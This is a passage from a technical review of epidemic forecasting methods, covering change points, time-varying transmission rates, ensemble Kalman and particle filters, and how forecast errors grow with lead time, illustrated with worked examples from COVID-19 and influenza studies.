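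White and León report that persistence forecasts did not improve in this way as forecastability rose. That mostly holds for the weighted interval score, but the forecasts' absolute errors also fell significantly in three of the four combinations of disease and season. Part of the effect therefore arises because smooth series are easier for any method to forecast.

The measure has limited use as a guide to the forecast horizon. It does not account for lead time, and White and León calculated it from complete seasons, which a forecaster does not have. Smoothing the data over a longer period also raises it, although smoothing adds no information about the future. Seasons with high peaks scored as more forecastable, yet hub forecasts tend to be worst during rapid growth. A series without regular cycles can sometimes be predicted from its mechanism. White and León cite the first US scenario projections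 for Omicron, which were accurate about the timing and size of the wave, presumably because modellers understood how a variant that escapes immunity would spread.

### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

In 2020 John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner published "Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed". They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, a lack of transparency and selective reporting, among other causes. They wanted modellers to keep forecasting, but to publish whole probability distributions and keep checking models against outcomes, as the hubs went on to do.

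Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied that the accuracy of single-number forecasts is the wrong test. They argued that epidemic sizes are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme outbreaks cause most of the harm, so governments should prepare for such outbreaks whether or not the central forecast is right.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020) had been more optimistic about short-term forecasts that April. They had published forecasts of cases and deaths almost daily since 20 March, and judged them largely reliable for the week ahead. They also noted that in economics, simple data-based methods have a long record of forecasting better than models built on theory.

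The hub results support Ioannidis and colleagues on case forecasts. At state level, most teams' forecasts were less accurate than a flat line, and observed counts fell outside the prediction intervals most often at the start of a wave, when hospitals most needed a warning. The results do not support their title as a general verdict on forecasting, since death forecasts had skill up to four weeks ahead and influenza ensembles beat persistence in all three seasons. Selective reporting is also much harder in a hub because every submission stays on record.

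Average scores do not settle Taleb and colleagues' objection, because a good average over many quiet weeks can hide a disastrous error in the one week that matters. But scoring only the disasters leads to what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicts a surge every week will score well if only surges are counted. The German model that forecast the Alpha upturn before the others would probably have scored very well in such an evaluation, despite its earlier false alarms.

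## Adding plateaus and change points to the transmission rate

The most direct way to handle a structural break is to add it to the model. Once transmission has visibly changed, the modeller gives β a new level from the date of the change and recalibrates. The model can then fit past data that no constant β could fit, and it forecasts from the latest level rather than a blend of old and new levels.

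### A smooth step between two levels

Cunha and colleagues let β change once in their model of Rio de Janeiro, with the formula

β(t) = β₀ + (β∞ − β₀)/2 × (1 + tanh(η(t − tβ)/2))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, so β moves from the first infection plateau, β₀, to the second, β∞, which can be higher or lower. β is halfway between them on the date tβ. The parameter η sets the speed of the change. β covers the middle 80% of the change in about 4.4/η days, which is two weeks if η is 0.3 per day and a day and a half if η is 3.

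The speed of the change in β matters least. In *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) simulated a halving of β in Germany over 1, 7 or 14 days. Case numbers were similar when the three changes were centred on the same day. In Rio the calibration gave an η of 5.8 per day, which completes most of the change in 18 hours. Daily counts cannot distinguish that from any other value above about 4, so a modeller could fix η and estimate one fewer parameter.

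The date of the change and the second level matter much more, and a short series may barely determine them. When Cunha and colleagues calibrated to the data for May 2020, β rose from 0.12 to 0.31 per day around day 146. In the best single simulation, the second level was 0.43 and the change came on day 153. If the days count from 1 January, as in the city's records, those dates are 25 May and 1 June. The second plateau would then have begun in the last week of data or just after it, leaving almost no data to calibrate its level.

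For several plateaus, the modeller adds up steps:

β(t) = β₀ + Σ (βᵢ − βᵢ₋₁)/2 × (1 + tanh(ηᵢ(t − tᵢ)/2))

Each step adds a level βᵢ, a date tᵢ and a speed ηᵢ, so describing β takes four estimated numbers with one step and ten with three. If two steps are slow and close together, β starts moving towards the second level before it has reached the first.

*Modeling Effect of Lockdowns and Other Effects on India Covid-19 Infections* (2021) applies the same idea to R₀, describing it as a sum of smooth rectangles, each with a rising and a falling edge. One rectangle represents India's 2020 wave and the other its 2021 wave. It is easy to add a term for another wave once that wave has happened. But Omicron reached India a few months after the paper appeared, and earlier data could not have determined the shape of a third rectangle.

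### Abrupt change points

Many modellers hold β constant between change points instead of using a smooth curve. Each change then adds two parameters to fit, the new level and its date, or only the level if the modeller picks the date in advance. Dehning and colleagues compromised by changing β linearly from one level to the next over a few days.

An abrupt drop in β can make new infections fall temporarily even if the epidemic is still growing, because new infections are proportional to β. With the German values (β of 0.41 and a recovery rate of 0.12 per day), halving β overnight halves new infections, but they then grow at a rate of 0.085 per day and return to their old level after about eight days. Dehning and colleagues point out this temporary fall. A forecaster who mistook it for the end of growth would wrongly forecast a decline.

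Models with many groups have more parameters to recalibrate at each change. The Italian SUIHTER model has 11, so varying all of them across eight phases would need 88 values. Parolini and colleagues let only four vary: the transmission rate and the rates at which isolated patients enter hospital, hospital patients enter intensive care, and intensive-care patients die. They kept the other seven constant, which reduced the total to 4 × 8 + 7 = 39 values.

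The main reason to use few change points is that a model with too many will fit noise instead of real changes in transmission. Overton and colleagues gave this reason for EpiBeds, which they fitted to hospital data and which could not assume a constant β through 2020. If a modeller allowed a new level every week and the counts had 20% noise, each growth rate would have a standard error of 0.038 per day. With the London latent and infectious periods, a steady R(t) of 1.5 would then appear to vary between about 1.2 and 1.8, and the forecast would continue from whatever value was estimated for the latest week.

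### Choosing the dates

Overton and colleagues chose their dates partly from policy and partly by looking at the curves. The table lists each date with the estimated R(t) from then on. The last column is a judgement about whether a forecaster could have identified the date at the time.

| Change point, 2020 | Reason for including it | R(t) from that date | Known at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Visible change in hospital trend | 3.02 | No |
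| 24 March | National lockdown | 0.67 | Yes |
| 11 April | Visible change in trend | 0.81 | No |
| 15 August | Visible rise in admissions | 1.62 | No |
| 6 September | Visible change in trend | 1.48 | No |
| 14 October | Merseyside enters the strictest tier of rules | 1.23 | Yes |
| 5 November | Second national lockdown | 0.80 | Yes |
| 18 November | Alpha variant, more social contact | 1.15 | No |

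All three policy dates mark falls in transmission. Transmission also rose three times, in April, August and November, but no one could have entered the dates of those rises into the model beforehand, and rises are the changes hospitals most need to know about.

The team also added a change point three weeks before the last data point, unless a major intervention already fell within those three weeks. Because admissions lag infections by about ten days, roughly eleven days of admissions reflect the final transmission level. This keeps the forecast close to current conditions, but the estimate of that level can be poor. The model calibrated to the first wave, with data to mid-September, estimated R(t) at 1.02 (interval 0.88 to 1.17) for its last stretch. The later fit, with data to the end of December, gave 1.62 from 15 August and 1.48 from 6 September. Part of the gap may come from changes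 in the data definitions and in patients' outcomes between the two fits.

The rule would not have corrected the forecast of 1 December, which missed the trend. The lockdown of 5 November was just over three weeks old by then, so the last change point would have fallen on 10 November. Admissions up to the end of November reflected about eight days of decline after that date and three days of growth, and a single transmission level fitted to both would still have produced a forecast of decline.

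The Italian phases followed changes in the rules, which works well for lockdowns. But Italian cases began doubling about every 15 days in late August 2020 and every 8 days in October. Parolini and colleagues list summer holidays, travel, reopened schools and colder weather among the likely causes, and not all of these involve a change in the rules.

### Statistical detection

A modeller can also estimate the dates from the data. Dehning and colleagues used Bayesian inference to fit an SIR model to German case reports up to 21 April 2020. They allowed up to three change points and expected them around 9, 16 and 23 March, when the government cancelled large events, closed schools and many shops, and banned most gatherings.

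| Estimated change | β before and after, per day | Growth rate afterwards, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March (2–9 March) | 0.43 to 0.25 | +0.12 |
| 15 March (13–17 March) | 0.25 to 0.15 | +0.02 |
| 23 March (20–25 March) | 0.15 to 0.09 | −0.03 |

The estimated change points closely match the policy dates partly because the prior distributions were centred on those dates, though wider priors gave consistent results. The estimates also depend on the delay between infection and report, which was 11.4 days in the full model. A simpler fit to the first two weeks of March gave 8.6 days, a value that came mostly from the prior. That shorter delay would move every change point about three days later.

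They used leave-one-out cross-validation to decide how many change points the data support. This method estimates how well a model predicts each data point from all the others, and lower scores are better. The score was 927 with no change point, 819 with one, 796 with two and 787 with three. The improvement from two to three is smaller than its standard error, so the case counts alone are not enough to tell whether there were two changes or three. In the model with two, the second change takes longer and accounts for part of the third.

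A forecaster who stopped at two change points would have projected growth of 2% a day while infections were shrinking by 3% a day, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of two after two weeks and four after four weeks. Cross-validation is not sensitive to this error because each held-out day still has neighbours on both sides, so it tests how well a model fills gaps rather than how well it extrapolates.

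Detecting a change also takes time. Dehning and colleagues estimate that a change takes about two weeks to show in case counts, and they warn that a government lifting restrictions would not see renewed growth for that long. Checking the case counts for changes more often does not remove this delay, and it produces more false alarms. A forecaster who runs an independent test every week at the 5% significance level will, on average, detect two or three changes a year that never happened.

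### Adding up overlapping waves

Some modellers leave β out and add up waves of cases instead. *The starting dates of COVID-19 multiple waves* (2022) describes cumulative deaths as

C(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−rᵢ(t − τᵢ)))

where Kᵢ is the final size of wave i, rᵢ its early growth rate and τᵢ its midpoint. Each term is the same S-shaped curve as the tanh step, applied to the running total instead of to transmission. N waves need 3N parameters. Every wave in this model ends by itself at size Kᵢ, and while a wave is still in its early growth the data say little about Kᵢ, just as early SEIR data say little about the peak.

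The sub-epidemic model links the waves, so that it needs only five parameters in total. Chowell, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *SpatialWavePredict*, present software for it. The cumulative cases Cᵢ of each sub-epidemic follow

dCᵢ/dt = r × Aᵢ₋₁(t) × Cᵢᵖ × (1 − Cᵢ/Kᵢ)

The exponent p lets early growth be slower than exponential. The switch Aᵢ₋₁ is 0 until the previous sub-epidemic passes a threshold number of cases, then 1, so each sub-epidemic triggers the next before ending. Sub-epidemic sizes follow a rule such as Kᵢ = K₀e^(−q(i−1)), where q is zero or positive.

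This model can therefore forecast a wave that has not started, which a fitted plateau cannot. But its later sub-epidemics are never larger than the first, so it cannot forecast a separate, bigger later wave like the American one in the winter of 2020–21. The forecast also depends heavily on the threshold. With K₀ = 1,000 and q = 0.24, Chowell and colleagues' formulas give 13 sub-epidemics and about 4,500 cases if the threshold is 50, but two sub-epidemics and about 1,800 cases if it is 650.

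They illustrate the software with daily US cases up to 11 May 2020, smoothed over seven days. The best-ranked version had three sub-epidemics and the next three had two each, but all four fitted the past about equally well, with weighted interval scores of 120 to 125. They acknowledge that different sets of sub-epidemics can add up to indistinguishable curves. They combined the top versions into averaged forecasts for the next 30 days, which scored between 2,926 and 3,491, more than 20 times worse than the fit. The 95% intervals contained 93–95% of the past data but only 60–77% of the new data.

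The averaged forecasts still scored 15–29% better than ARIMA, although ARIMA's wider intervals had better coverage, at 90%. The comparison covers only one forecast date, when the US curve was fairly flat, so it shows how the method works more than how well it forecasts.

### What a new plateau does for a forecast

An added plateau describes a change that has already appeared in the data. The three forecasts that missed Rio's wave of July 2020 used data only up to 25 June, 2 July and 9 July. If transmission rose at the beginning of July and patients reached hospital about ten days later, these data contained at most a trace of the new wave. In August, a model with a second step in the transmission rate could have reproduced the July wave, but in early July the date and level of that step would have been guesses.

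Once the change is visible, the estimate of the new transmission level depends mainly on the data after the change. The table shows how a forecast improves as those data accumulate, assuming 20% noise and a separate growth rate r fitted to the data after the change. The factors assume that the estimate of r is off by one standard error.

| Days of data since the break | Standard error of r | Forecast off by, 14 days ahead | Forecast off by, 28 days ahead |
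|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.038 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 14 | 0.013 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 0.007 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 28 | 0.005 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If r jumps by 0.08 per day, as in the earlier example, a forecast that keeps the old rate is off by a factor of 9.4 at 28 days. Adding a new plateau after one week of data reduces this to a factor of 2.9, which is still too inaccurate for planning beds a month ahead. With a week of data, the plateau adds more error than it removes if the true change in r is below about 0.038 per day. The days in the table start when the change reaches the data, which for admissions is about ten days after the break.

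These figures would be the same for a rolling window that started at the break. Unlike the rolling window, though, a model with plateaus can still use older data to estimate everything else, including reporting delays, the number of people already infected and the level of infections on the day of the break. If the modeller knows that level and the exact date, the new growth curve must start from a known point. The standard error after one week then falls from 0.038 to 0.017, and the forecast 28 days ahead is off by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 2.9.

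This advantage disappears quickly if the date is wrong. Suppose the modeller places the change three days too early. The fitted line then has to start rising before the epidemic does, and after a week of data it captures only 43% of the change. For a jump of 0.08, that is a bias of 0.046 per day, more than the noise alone would cause with no date. Dehning and colleagues' dates were uncertain by about this much, two to four days either way, even though they had a month of later data.

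### Boundaries set with hindsight

Studies that fit several waves usually set the boundaries between them after the waves are over. *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues, 2025) fitted New York City's weekly cases from June to December 2020. One model ran continuously through all 27 weeks. Another used the same constant β but restarted in each of three waves with a new number of infectious people. Restarting cut the root mean square error by 48.6%, from 2,638 to 1,356 cases a week.

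Barboza and colleagues report that they set the boundaries, 2 August and 18 October, by inspecting the case curve. They calibrated and scored the models on the same weeks, and note that only held-out data could show whether the better fit means better forecasts. The 48.6% therefore measures how much better the model fits the curve in three pieces than in one. A forecaster in the third week of October would have had to decide, from one or two rising counts, whether a new wave had begun. The scores also leave out the first week of each wave, because the restarted model produces no cases for it.

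Restarting the model also returns everyone infected in earlier waves to the susceptible group. This hardly matters in the study if few infections went unreported, because confirmed cases were only 1.5% of the city's population. After several large waves, though, it would make the model overestimate how far the next one could spread.

In a further version, which also modelled people's response to the epidemic, Barboza and colleagues gave each wave its own β. The medians were 0.98, 1.00 and 1.40 per week, but each 95% interval ran from below 0.5 to about 2.8 or 2.9, nearly the whole range the modellers had allowed. Fitting a separate β for each wave therefore does not show that the data are enough to distinguish them. The intervals are wide partly because a higher β and a stronger response to rising cases can cancel out.

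The reason for a change point can also depend on information that became available only later. British officials announced the Alpha variant in mid-December 2020, so nobody forecasting on 1 December could have used its spread to justify a change point on 18 November. Cunha and colleagues took the July start of Rio's second wave from *The starting dates of COVID-19 multiple waves*, a retrospective analysis published in 2022.

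A fair test would fix the rule for adding plateaus before the test starts and apply it at every forecast origin, using only the counts and policy announcements available on that day. The EpiBeds rule of three weeks and the Italian practice of starting a phase after each change in restrictions both meet this requirement, but a list of dates compiled at the end of the year does not. The forecast origins have to include quiet periods, when a new plateau only adds noise, and the first weeks of each wave, when the change barely shows in the data. A model with an extra plateau should also have to forecast better than the same model calibrated to a short rolling window, which gives a recent growth rate without any decision about when the wave began.

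## Letting the transmission rate vary continuously

A forecaster who adds plateaus has to decide when each change in transmission happened. Letting β change a little every day avoids this, and the model follows a new wave as soon as it appears in the counts. *Semi-Markov Models with Particle-Based Bayesian Inference for Epidemics* (2026) notes that change-point models are easy to interpret but usually describe transmission through abrupt shifts. A continuous β can also follow gradual changes, but its past values do not determine its future ones, so every forecast needs a rule for extending it.

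### Estimating a β that moves

Many models give β a random walk on the log scale:

log β(t + 1) = log β(t) + ν × z(t)

where z(t) is a new draw from a standard normal distribution each day, and the volatility ν sets the size of a typical daily change. Working with the logarithm keeps β positive. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* uses the continuous-time version in a stochastic SEIR model. If ν is 0.05, β typically changes by about 5% in a day and by about 19% in two weeks, because rises and falls partly cancel out.

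A small volatility ν has much the same effect as a long calibration window. Temfack and Wyse estimate the volatility from the case counts and update it as new counts arrive. When data are sparse, the steps between changes in transmission should be longer. For example, *Alternative epidemic indicators for COVID-19 in three settings* fits a compartmental model to weekly excess deaths and lets transmission change only every two weeks.

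Albani and colleagues estimate β one day at a time, choosing the value that best reproduces that day's reported infections, with a penalty proportional to (β(t) − β(t − 1))². The penalty has the same effect as assuming that β follows a random walk with normally distributed steps.

A spline needs far fewer numbers than a separate value for each day. It is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at chosen dates, called nodes. In *A Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model with Spline-Based Identification of Time-Varying Transmission*, Melhani, Sferlazza and colleagues (2026) modelled Italy's third COVID-19 wave, from January to May 2021. They used five nodes each for transmission and vaccination, or ten numbers in total, where daily values would have taken 300. Using three nodes gave a much worse fit than five, and using seven barely improved it.

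For the Irish government's model, Gleeson and colleagues put the spline on the case counts instead and worked backwards from it to β. In the basic SEIR model, if g(t) is the smoothed number of people who become infectious each day and g′ is its daily change, the steps are:

E = g/σ

new infections per day = g + g′/σ

dI/dt = g − γI, which gives I

β = (new infections × N) / (S × I)

S is the population minus everyone infected so far. With the London latent and infectious periods, if 1,000 people become infectious each day and that number grows by 5% a day, there are about 1,185 new infections a day and 2,222 infectious people. βS/N is therefore 0.533 and R(t) is 1.33, which matches the growth-rate formula.

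The Irish model also has groups for people without symptoms, people in isolation and people waiting for a test result, so the calculation has to differentiate the case curve three times, magnifying noise each time. Gleeson and colleagues point out that another team, which used unsmoothed counts, sometimes obtained negative values of β. In Gleeson and colleagues' results, transmission crossed the threshold between growth and decline near, but not exactly on, the dates when Ireland changed its movement restrictions. They take this as a reason to estimate β from the data instead of fixing the dates in advance.

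### Updating the model with each observation

Weather forecasters correct their models with every new batch of measurements, a procedure called data assimilation. Epidemic forecasters use the same methods to update the model's parameters and the number of people in each group. They run an ensemble of several hundred copies of the model, each with a different β and different group sizes, and compare each copy's forecast with the next reported count.

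Suppose the copies forecast 1,000 cases for the coming week on average, with a standard deviation of 150. The agency then reports 1,300, and the forecaster assumes a reporting error with a standard deviation of 100. An ensemble Kalman filter gives the observation the weight

150² / (150² + 100²) = 0.69

so the estimate moves 69% of the way to the reported count, to 1,208. Its standard deviation falls to 83.

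The filter then corrects β, which nobody observes. Say β averages 0.50 across the copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and has a correlation of 0.8 with the forecast number of cases. On average, a copy's β is then higher by 0.8 × 0.05/150, or about 0.00027, for each additional case it forecast. The case estimate rose by 208, so the filter raises β by about 0.055, to 0.555. It corrects the number of susceptible people in the same way. The forecaster runs the updated copies forward to the next observation, or further ahead to make a forecast.

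A widely used version, the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, moves each copy by a calculated amount without adding random noise. In this example, a copy that had forecast 1,150 cases moves to 1,291. The method assumes that the unobserved quantities are linearly related to the observed one and that the distributions are normal. *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks* (Pei and Shaman, 2017) describes it as strictly optimal only for linear models, though it works satisfactorily when relationships are nearly linear.

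A particle filter does not need these assumptions. It weights each copy by the probability of the observed count given that copy's forecast, then duplicates the copies with large weights and discards those with small ones. With the same reporting error, a copy that forecast 1,300 cases gets about seven times the weight of one that forecast 1,100, and about 3,000 times the weight of one that forecast 900. After a sudden jump in transmission, a few copies may therefore have nearly all the weight.

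In Kalman filters, repeated updates can shrink the ensemble's spread too far. If the standard deviation of the forecasts had fallen from 150 to 50, the same report of 1,300 would get a weight of only 0.2, and the estimate would move by 60 cases instead of 208. Pei and Shaman prevent this by widening the ensemble by 2% before each weekly update. A random walk in β helps similarly because it adds uncertainty every day.

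### Which β to use after the last data point

All these methods estimate β up to the forecast origin. After that, the forecaster can hold β at its latest value, continue its recent trend or let it return to an average. The table applies each rule to a hypothetical epidemic that is growing by 5% a day and whose growth rate r has been rising by 0.002 per day. In the last column, r shrinks towards zero by 63% every two weeks. The figures are multiples of today's infections.

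| Days ahead | Hold the latest value | Continue the trend | Return to an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 28 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 1.8 |

The three models would fit the past identically, but their forecasts differ by 13% after a week and by a factor of almost five after four weeks. Letting R(t) return to an average makes sense because growing epidemics tend to provoke restrictions and caution, which push R(t) back towards 1. If R(t) returns to 1, the forecast gradually becomes flat, much like a persistence forecast.

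The Irish advisers treated future β as an assumption and presented scenarios. For a calibration that ended on 11 November 2020, one scenario held the reproduction number at 0.9, and the other set it at 0.5 for three weeks and at 1.4 from 2 December. With the London periods, the second scenario would have about a fifth as many daily infections as the first on 2 December, but about 65% more four weeks later. Gleeson and colleagues found that the choice of future reproduction number mattered more than the uncertainty in all the model's other parameters. The credible intervals around each scenario do not include uncertainty in its reproduction number.

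*Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity and effective transmissibility*, by Porebski, Venkatramanan and colleagues, describes UVA-adaptive, a model that a University of Virginia team built for US scenario projections. The team estimated β week by week for each state, then projected it by continuing a smoothed version of its recent values, with random variation of up to 15% either way. For winter, they also raised β in a straight line from September until it reached 1.6 times its baseline at the end of December, then brought it back down by March.

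The winter factor was estimated from one season, 2020–21, by treating changes in β during those months as mainly seasonal. Restrictions and the Alpha variant also affected transmission that winter, so the factor may not apply to other winters. Even so, raising β every autumn is probably safer than holding it at its September value until spring.

### How wide the interval should be

If β can change every day in the past, it can also change every day in the future, and a forecast interval should allow for that. Suppose the growth rate r takes a random walk with daily steps of standard deviation τ. A step that comes u days after the forecast origin affects growth on the remaining h − u days, so it shifts log infections on day h by h − u times its size. The steps are independent, so their variances add up:

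variance = Σ τ²(h − u)² ≈ τ²h³/3

The standard error of the forecast on the log scale is therefore τ√(h³/3). Doubling the lead time multiplies this error by 2.8 but only doubles the error from misestimating a constant r. The table compares the two errors for τ = 0.01 and a standard error of 0.01 per day in today's r.

| Days ahead | Log error from estimating r | Log error from drift in r | Half-width of the 95% interval, both errors |
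|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.11 | factor of 1.3 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.30 | factor of 1.9 |
| 28 | 0.28 | 0.86 | factor of 5.8 |

After three days, drift in r causes more error than uncertainty in the estimate of today's r. In general, this happens after 3s²/τ² days, where s is the standard error of that estimate. Even if a forecaster knew today's r exactly, the typical error would reach 10% after about six and a half days and 20% after ten. Halving τ would lengthen both times by only about 60%.

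A τ of 0.01 is plausible when rules and behaviour are changing quickly. With the London periods, it corresponds to daily changes in β of about 6%, and an R(t) that started at 1 would typically move to about 0.7 or 1.35 after four weeks. In a calm period τ may be much smaller, and a model that estimates it from calm data will produce narrow intervals. At four weeks, drift alone gives an interval that extends a factor of 5.3 either way for τ = 0.01, but only 1.65 for τ = 0.003.

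A random walk also understates the effect of sudden breaks. Breaks of ±0.08 that occur on average once every 100 days, as in the earlier example, add the same variance per day as a random walk with τ = 0.008. At four weeks, the random walk's 95% interval extends a factor of 3.8 in either direction, but it would contain the outcome only about 90% of the time, because a break in the first 11 days would carry infections outside it.

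With the 15% variation in UVA-adaptive, infections after a week range from about 0.84 to 1.18 times the central forecast if R(t) is 1 and each simulation keeps its own β. This is similar to the interval for τ = 0.01. After four weeks, infections range from half to about twice the central forecast, which is much narrower than the corresponding interval for τ = 0.01. The full projections are wider because Porebski and colleagues also vary the reported fraction, the reporting delay, and the latent and infectious periods.

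### Tests of the rules

Albani and colleagues compared four rules for extending β in New York City, Chicago, British Columbia and the state of São Paulo, using forecasts updated daily until the end of 2021. The "hold" rule used the five-day average described earlier, and the "trend" rule extended a straight line through the last ten daily values of β. The third rule fitted repeating waves to the last 30 values, and the fourth used a random process that returns to an average, calibrated to the same 30 values. The table gives the median error in total infections over the forecast period, as a range across the four places.

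| Rule for β | 10 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the recent average | 7–8% | 23–28% | 60–84% |
| Continue the trend | 7–10% | 22–34% | 50–88% |
| Repeat 30-day waves | 10–23% | 19–49% | 46–91% |
| Return to an average | 5–6% | 23–33% | 74–82% |

Letting β return to an average was the most accurate rule at ten days in all four places. Part of its advantage may come from starting at the latest β rather than a five-day average, which is about two days out of date. At 30 days no rule was consistently best, and at 90 days every rule had large median errors. The repeating waves matched past values of β closely but did worst at ten days everywhere. Albani and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They recommend treating forecasts beyond 45 days as qualitative only. A more detailed model with age groups and levels of severity gave similar errors in New York.

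The paper also reports that the rule of returning to an average predicted the size of four waves in New York City over about 45 days, including the Omicron wave. That claim is too strong, because the first test period began on 5 April 2020, when the city's first wave was already near its peak, and the last ended on 13 December 2021, before most of the city's Omicron cases. The paper also gives 9 November as the last day of data for a forecast that starts on 1 November, so either the date is a misprint or the calibration and test periods overlap. The rule's 90% intervals did contain the reported totals in all four periods, which is modest evidence that a random β gives more realistic uncertainty. The "hold" rule's intervals missed the totals in the second and fourth periods after 20 to 30 days.

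Davarci and colleagues extended their splines four weeks ahead, penalizing the slope at the end to prevent sudden surges. They tested forecasts starting from two dates in August 2020. In forecasts made with 152 days of data, the error in California's cumulative cases grew from 3% in the first week to 25% in the fourth, and the error in Florida's deaths grew from 6% to 38%. These are large errors for cumulative counts. New York's case error stayed at or below 2%.

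With two more weeks of data, the fourth-week errors in cases fell below 4% in all five states. The extra data gave the model a better estimate of recent β, but the later forecasts also covered a different two-week period, so comparing forecasts from only two dates cannot show how much of the improvement came from the data.

Data assimilation has its best record in forecasting seasonal influenza. According to *Application progress of ensemble forecast technology in influenza forecast*, an early system predicted the timing of New York City's peaks about seven weeks ahead in tests on the 2003 to 2008 seasons. Forecasters typically calibrate such a system to data from the season so far, then run it to the season's end, as *Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States* describes.

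Pei and Shaman tried to improve these forecasts by correcting the errors that the Kalman filter leaves behind. In their model, β depends on humidity and recovered people gradually lose immunity. At each forecast, they slightly changed the number of susceptible people in each copy of the model, ran it for a week and recorded how much the predicted cases changed. The relationship was curved, so the filter's linear correction could not capture it. They fitted a cubic curve, used it to find the error in the susceptible number that would explain the remaining gap between forecast and data, and removed that error. They did the same for the maximum reproduction number.

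They tested the method on 95 US cities from 2003 to 2014, leaving out the two seasons affected by the 2009 pandemic. At lead times of two weeks or more, the corrected forecasts placed the peak within a week of the true date more often than the standard filter did, with the clearest gains between two and six weeks. The corrected forecasts were also more accurate about the height of the peak and the total number infected at lead times of one to six weeks. Forecasts of the peak's date and height tended to be more accurate when the copies' predicted peak dates were close together, so a forecaster can judge reliability from the ensemble's spread.

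Pei, Cane and Shaman (2019), in *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza*, found that errors in the starting state and random fluctuations grow in similar ways. They used the fastest-growing errors to choose a better spread for the ensemble, which improved influenza forecasts one to four weeks ahead in the same 95 cities.

This success does not carry over easily to a new pandemic. These influenza models predict much of the future course of β from the average humidity for the time of year. Correcting the estimated number of susceptible people helps them forecast the depletion that ends a seasonal wave, but it cannot predict a lockdown or a new variant.

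### One Italian forecast, two verdicts

The choice of score can also decide whether a continuous-β model seems to work. Melhani and colleagues calibrated their Italian model to data from 1 January to 30 April 2021 and forecast May. They scored it with

R² = 1 − Σ(observed − forecast)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and a forecast no better than the average of the observed values has an R² of 0. (This R² is not a reproduction number.) The model's R² was 0.897 for patients in hospital and −2.39 for cumulative deaths. Restarting the model from the observed state on 30 April raised the R² for deaths to 0.854.

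The difference arises because the model's death total was already wrong by about 1,800 at the end of April, or 1.5% of some 122,000 deaths. That error carried over into every day of May, when few deaths were added. For a total that rises steadily, a forecast of no further deaths scores −3, so −2.39 is only slightly better.

Restarting the forecast from the official death toll is fair, because a forecaster on 30 April would have known that toll. But Melhani and colleagues report the restarted forecast's typical error, 581 deaths, as 0.5% of all deaths since the pandemic began, which makes it look small. They put the number of deaths in May at about 3,000, but their scores and errors imply about 5,300. Using 5,300, the error is about 11% of the deaths the model had to forecast. Scoring daily deaths would have avoided this problem, and simply continuing April's trend would have provided a baseline.

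The β behind the May forecast is also uncertain. The model holds β at the value of its last node, on day 150, but the calibration data end on day 120. Those data barely constrain the last node, because up to day 120 it affects only the shape of the curve as it approaches the previous node. Melhani and colleagues describe the rule as continuing late-April levels. In their calibration to all five months, however, β is 0.275 per day around 23 April and 0.405 on 30 May. By their formula, those values correspond to basic reproduction numbers of about 0.94 and 1.38, so whether infections would grow or shrink without immunity depends on which value the forecast uses.

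### What a fitted β absorbs

A β that can take any value also compensates for errors elsewhere in the model, such as a drifting reported fraction ρ. In the earlier example of a level epidemic in which ρ doubles over four weeks, the fitted β rises by about 16% with the London periods. A forecaster who keeps using that β after testing stops expanding will forecast twice as many cases as actually occur four weeks later.

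In *Real-Time Mechanistic Bayesian Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, Gibson, Reich and Sheldon fit an SEIR-based model to cases and deaths together, estimating reporting discrepancies in both alongside a varying transmission rate β. This helps to separate the effects of testing from those of transmission if the share of infected people who die is stable.

Porebski and colleagues call β their "catch-all" parameter because it represents variants, restrictions and behaviour, as well as errors in the data and effects that the model leaves out. When they related β to the share of each variant, their estimates of Alpha's and Delta's transmission advantages agreed with other studies. Changes in β were also associated with changes in mask wearing and mobility. But they acknowledge that these effects are hard to separate. Forecasters need to separate them because a variant's advantage will probably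 persist after a holiday's effect has ended.

A model that assumes too little immunity can also fit recent cases by using a β that is too low, as in the earlier example of unreported infections. The fitted β then drifts downwards as more people catch the disease, and the forecaster may mistake this drift for a change in behaviour.

The latest values of β matter most for the forecast but are the least certain, because there are few or no later data to help determine them. For example, if a forecaster fits a parabola to 28 days of log cases with 20% noise, the standard error of the growth rate r is 0.005 per day in the middle of the window and 0.018 on the last day. Fitting a straight line avoids this loss of precision but assumes that r has been constant. The delay between infection and report makes the latest values even less certain.

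New data can change the end of a fitted curve more than the earlier part. Davarci and colleagues used splines to fit five rates in each of five states. Adding two more weeks of data left most of the earlier values almost unchanged, with a median difference of 0.007 per day, but moved individual rates at the end of the original data by up to 0.076 per day. The added data raised New York's final transmission rate and turned a flat trend in Illinois into a slight decline.

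## Anticipating the next change in transmission

Adding plateaus or letting β drift helps a model adjust to a change in transmission that has already begun. To anticipate a change, some forecasters model how people respond to danger, include the effects of winter and new variants, or track data that change before hospital admissions do. Others explicitly assume a change and project its effects.

### Letting caution lower transmission

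People tend to see fewer others when many are dying, and to return to normal when the danger fades. A modeller can write this into the SEIR equations by making β depend on recent deaths, so that transmission falls and recovers without any dates from the modeller. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, did this in a deliberately simple model called SEIRb, in which b stands for behaviour. It keeps the four SEIR groups and sets

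β = β₀ × w / (1 + αf′)^g

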